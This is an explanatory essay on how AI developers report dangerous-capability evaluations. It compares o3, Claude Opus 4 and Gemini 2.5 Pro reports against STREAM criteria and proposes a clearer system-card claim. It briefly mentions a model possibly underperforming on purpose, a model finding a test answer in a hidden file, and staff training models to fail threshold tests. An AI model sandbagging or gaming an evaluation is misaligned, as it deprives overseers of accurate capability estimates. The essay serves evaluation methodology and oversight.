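In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, checked how far three reports from spring 2025 met STREAM's criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

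| Report | Criteria met at least partly, for one benchmark |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 on one with long answers about biological risks |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |
| Best practice found in any of the three | 16 of 23, of which 8 were fully met |

A developer that copied its competitors' best practices could have met more than two-thirds of the criteria instead of about half. For example, on a virology test, Google reported confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no confidence intervals.

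None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. These included providing an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not explain how the results would have to combine to change its overall judgement.

These figures are probably a little unfair to the companies, because STREAM did not exist when they wrote their reports. The figures probably also make the industry look a little more open than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, and other developers had published little or nothing about these tests. The grading also required judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the evaluations, although only one made the first assessment of Gemini's, and the companies had a chance to object.

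Research papers have similar gaps. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the share of such papers that do could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. But when Navaie graded eight influential papers more strictly, none earned any credit for a structured account of uncertainty, which would include observations that could refute the claim. Authors seem much more willing to admit they might be wrong than to say what evidence would refute their claims.

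The missing details can change what a reader concludes. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models solve problems with laboratory experiments. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from several. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who relied on the first result would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than a model already on the market. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but the difference in results shows why item 6 includes the scoring rule.

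The lack of human baselines similarly limited the Gemini report. Readers could see only that the new model did somewhat better than earlier ones. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others. They note beneath their chart that people taking the virology test had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one, so that comparison favors the model.

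An evaluation report should state how many questions the test has and include an example, because readers can't interpret even an accurate score without them. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points either way. Without an example, readers also can't tell whether the questions test knowledge of facts anyone could look up or the kind of planning a weapons programme would need.

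Later tests show why the model version and the limits on elicitation matter. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at another point in its development. The newer checkpoint did better and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated company networks. A report that named only "Mythos Preview" would leave readers unsure which result applied. The institute also capped how much text a model could process. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without this cap, models would have succeeded too often to calculate a time horizon reliably.

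SecureBio stated its test conditions clearly in its 2026 report on GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, and found that the model outscored the human experts on its question-based tests. A reader can see from this that the result measures what the model knows, not what a customer could get past the filter.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM knowing that developers may have to write these reports quickly, before a commercial release, and found that a few sentences were enough to address many of its criteria. Human baselines are the main exception. In one of their invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour and have eight hours for the test, which could cost $24,000 before bonuses. But a developer can leave out the baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison. Limited time and money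 also don't explain the gaps that all three companies shared, because printing a sample question or writing down which result would have changed the developer's mind takes little of either.

Independent verification costs more, and Navaie acknowledges that a company that pays for it is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

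### What can a developer keep secret?

A report on biological tests could help someone build a weapon, and a full account of elicitation could teach attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers therefore have good reasons to withhold some details. Under STREAM, they lose no marks for this if they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant point in the report. They can also redact the dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a virus, and still show how difficult the question is.

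Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure: public release, release with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that includes someone independent of the study decides which level applies. It has to record five things:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce the danger
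- which level of disclosure it chose
- when it will reconsider

The public sees that the committee has withheld something, what kind of material it is, and who signed the decision. DeepMind's reviewers similarly ask developers to disclose that private evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Otherwise, a reader may think the published evidence is the whole case, or that a claim has no support when its support is private.

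An outside body's confirmation is useful only if readers know what it examined. "An independent institute confirmed that our elicitation was thorough" is as vague as the claims it is supposed to support. The institute should state which model it had access to, for how long, whether it ran its own tests, and what would have led it to refuse to confirm the claim.

Secrecy is a weak reason to leave out the falsification conditions, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a developer's statement that "we would have reached a different conclusion if the model had scored above 60% on this test."

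### Thresholds that become targets

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a threshold with an invented test of laboratory skills on which novices score 60%. Before the test, the developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only some evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests. This is a good format because the developer gives the two results different weights and explains why.

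The developer should also state how the threshold accounts for chance. If such a test has 48 questions, a model that would get 65% right in the long run would still score below 60% about 21% of the time. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 60%, so that a developer could not benefit from using a short, imprecise test.

When several tests bear on one conclusion, the developer has to explain how it will combine their results. In another of STREAM's examples, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that red teams get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. This rule is clear enough to be falsifiable, but it could fail badly. A model that improved novices' performance by 80 percentage points and had safeguards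 that never worked would stay at the lower level if it met none of the other three conditions. The developer could fix this by giving each condition a second, higher threshold that is enough on its own to move the model to the higher level.

If a company can release a model only when its test score is below a fixed threshold, its staff have a reason to keep the score low. They might put less effort into elicitation, or train the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It is a serious objection to fixed thresholds, but it doesn't justify choosing the threshold after seeing the results, because staff could then more easily get the same outcome by setting the threshold above the score.

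A better answer is to publish the rule and keep some of the tasks secret. If an outside body holds half of the tasks and the model does much better on those than on the developer's half, something is wrong with the developer's tests. Navaie also proposes choosing claims for independent checks by lottery, so that a developer can't predict which ones will be picked. If the lottery picks one claim in ten and a developer has made five unsupported claims, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them gets checked.

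Reed and colleagues ask a company to publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. They do not ask for binding thresholds, and they accept that the company may want to weigh all the evidence together and may learn something that changes its interpretation. If the company does change its mind, readers can see that and judge its reasons.

### A sentence from a system card, rewritten

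Suppose the developer of the 40 intrusion exercises improves its testing, tries a new model and writes this in the system card:

> Extensive testing found that the model has no meaningful ability to attack computer networks.

Almost every word could mean several things. "The model" might be the released product or an earlier checkpoint, "meaningful" has no threshold, and "attack" might or might not include helping a human attacker. Using the twelve items, the developer could have written this instead:

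> **Claim.** Our 3 March checkpoint cannot break into our practice company network (gain control of its main server) without human help. We make no claim about how much the model could help a person. **Test.** The 40 exercises cover the steps of such a break-in. Six junior security testers who had broken into the network each solved at least 20 of them. We trained the model not to refuse, and gave it standard security tools and eight hours per exercise. **Rule.** On 20 February, before testing, we decided to make this claim only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate was below 20%. **Result.** We excluded four exercises because the software crashed. The model solved 2 of the other 36, or 6%, with an interval from 1% to 19%. It also found one answer in a hidden file, which we counted as a failure. **Doubts.** The model may have underperformed on purpose.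 To check our methods, we trained ten copies of an older model to hide their intrusion skills, and we uncovered the skills in eight. **Expiry.** The claim lapses on 1 September, or earlier if we train the model further or give it new tools. **Changes.** In our last report, "attack" included attacks with human help.

A reader of the original sentence would probably have inferred that customers could not use the product to attack anyone. The new version does not support that inference, because it does not cover attacks with human help. It also does not show that the model is less capable than the last one, because the developer has changed the definition.

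A reader can now estimate how strong the evidence is, which the original sentence gave no basis for doing. Suppose the reader was 80% sure before the test that the model could not break into the practice network. The developer uncovered hidden skills in eight of ten trials, so the reader might assume that a capable model would have had a 20% chance of passing unnoticed. If an incapable model would always pass, the result should make the reader about 95% sure. Because there were only ten trials, the detection probability is uncertain, and values within its 95% confidence interval give answers between 88% and 99%.

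Readers of the new version can also see two problems that were not visible in the original sentence. The first is that the developer did not count the run involving the hidden file as a success. If it had, the model would have solved 3 of 36 exercises, the upper end of the interval would have been 22%, and the claim would have failed the developer's own rule. A critic could reasonably insist on counting that run, because finding hidden files is part of breaking into a network.

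The claim also doesn't cover the released version if the developer kept training the model after 3 March. The developer would then have to repeat the exercises on that version, and the results might differ, as they did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

Staff could fill in all twelve items without thinking about them. They could copy the expiry conditions from the last report, or list trivial doubts and leave out the one that worries them. Navaie admits that a company with enough money could produce convincing but hollow paperwork, and relies on random checks and a public channel for corrections to make this risky.

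A company could also test the report on readers before publishing it. It could give several outsiders the draft and a list of invented future events, and ask which events would refute the claim. For the rewritten entry, the list might include a customer using the product to plan a break-in, the 3 March checkpoint taking over the practice network's main server, and an updated model taking over that server. Only the second would refute the claim. If the readers disagree with each other or with the engineers who ran the tests, the company needs to rewrite the claim, even if the report looks complete.
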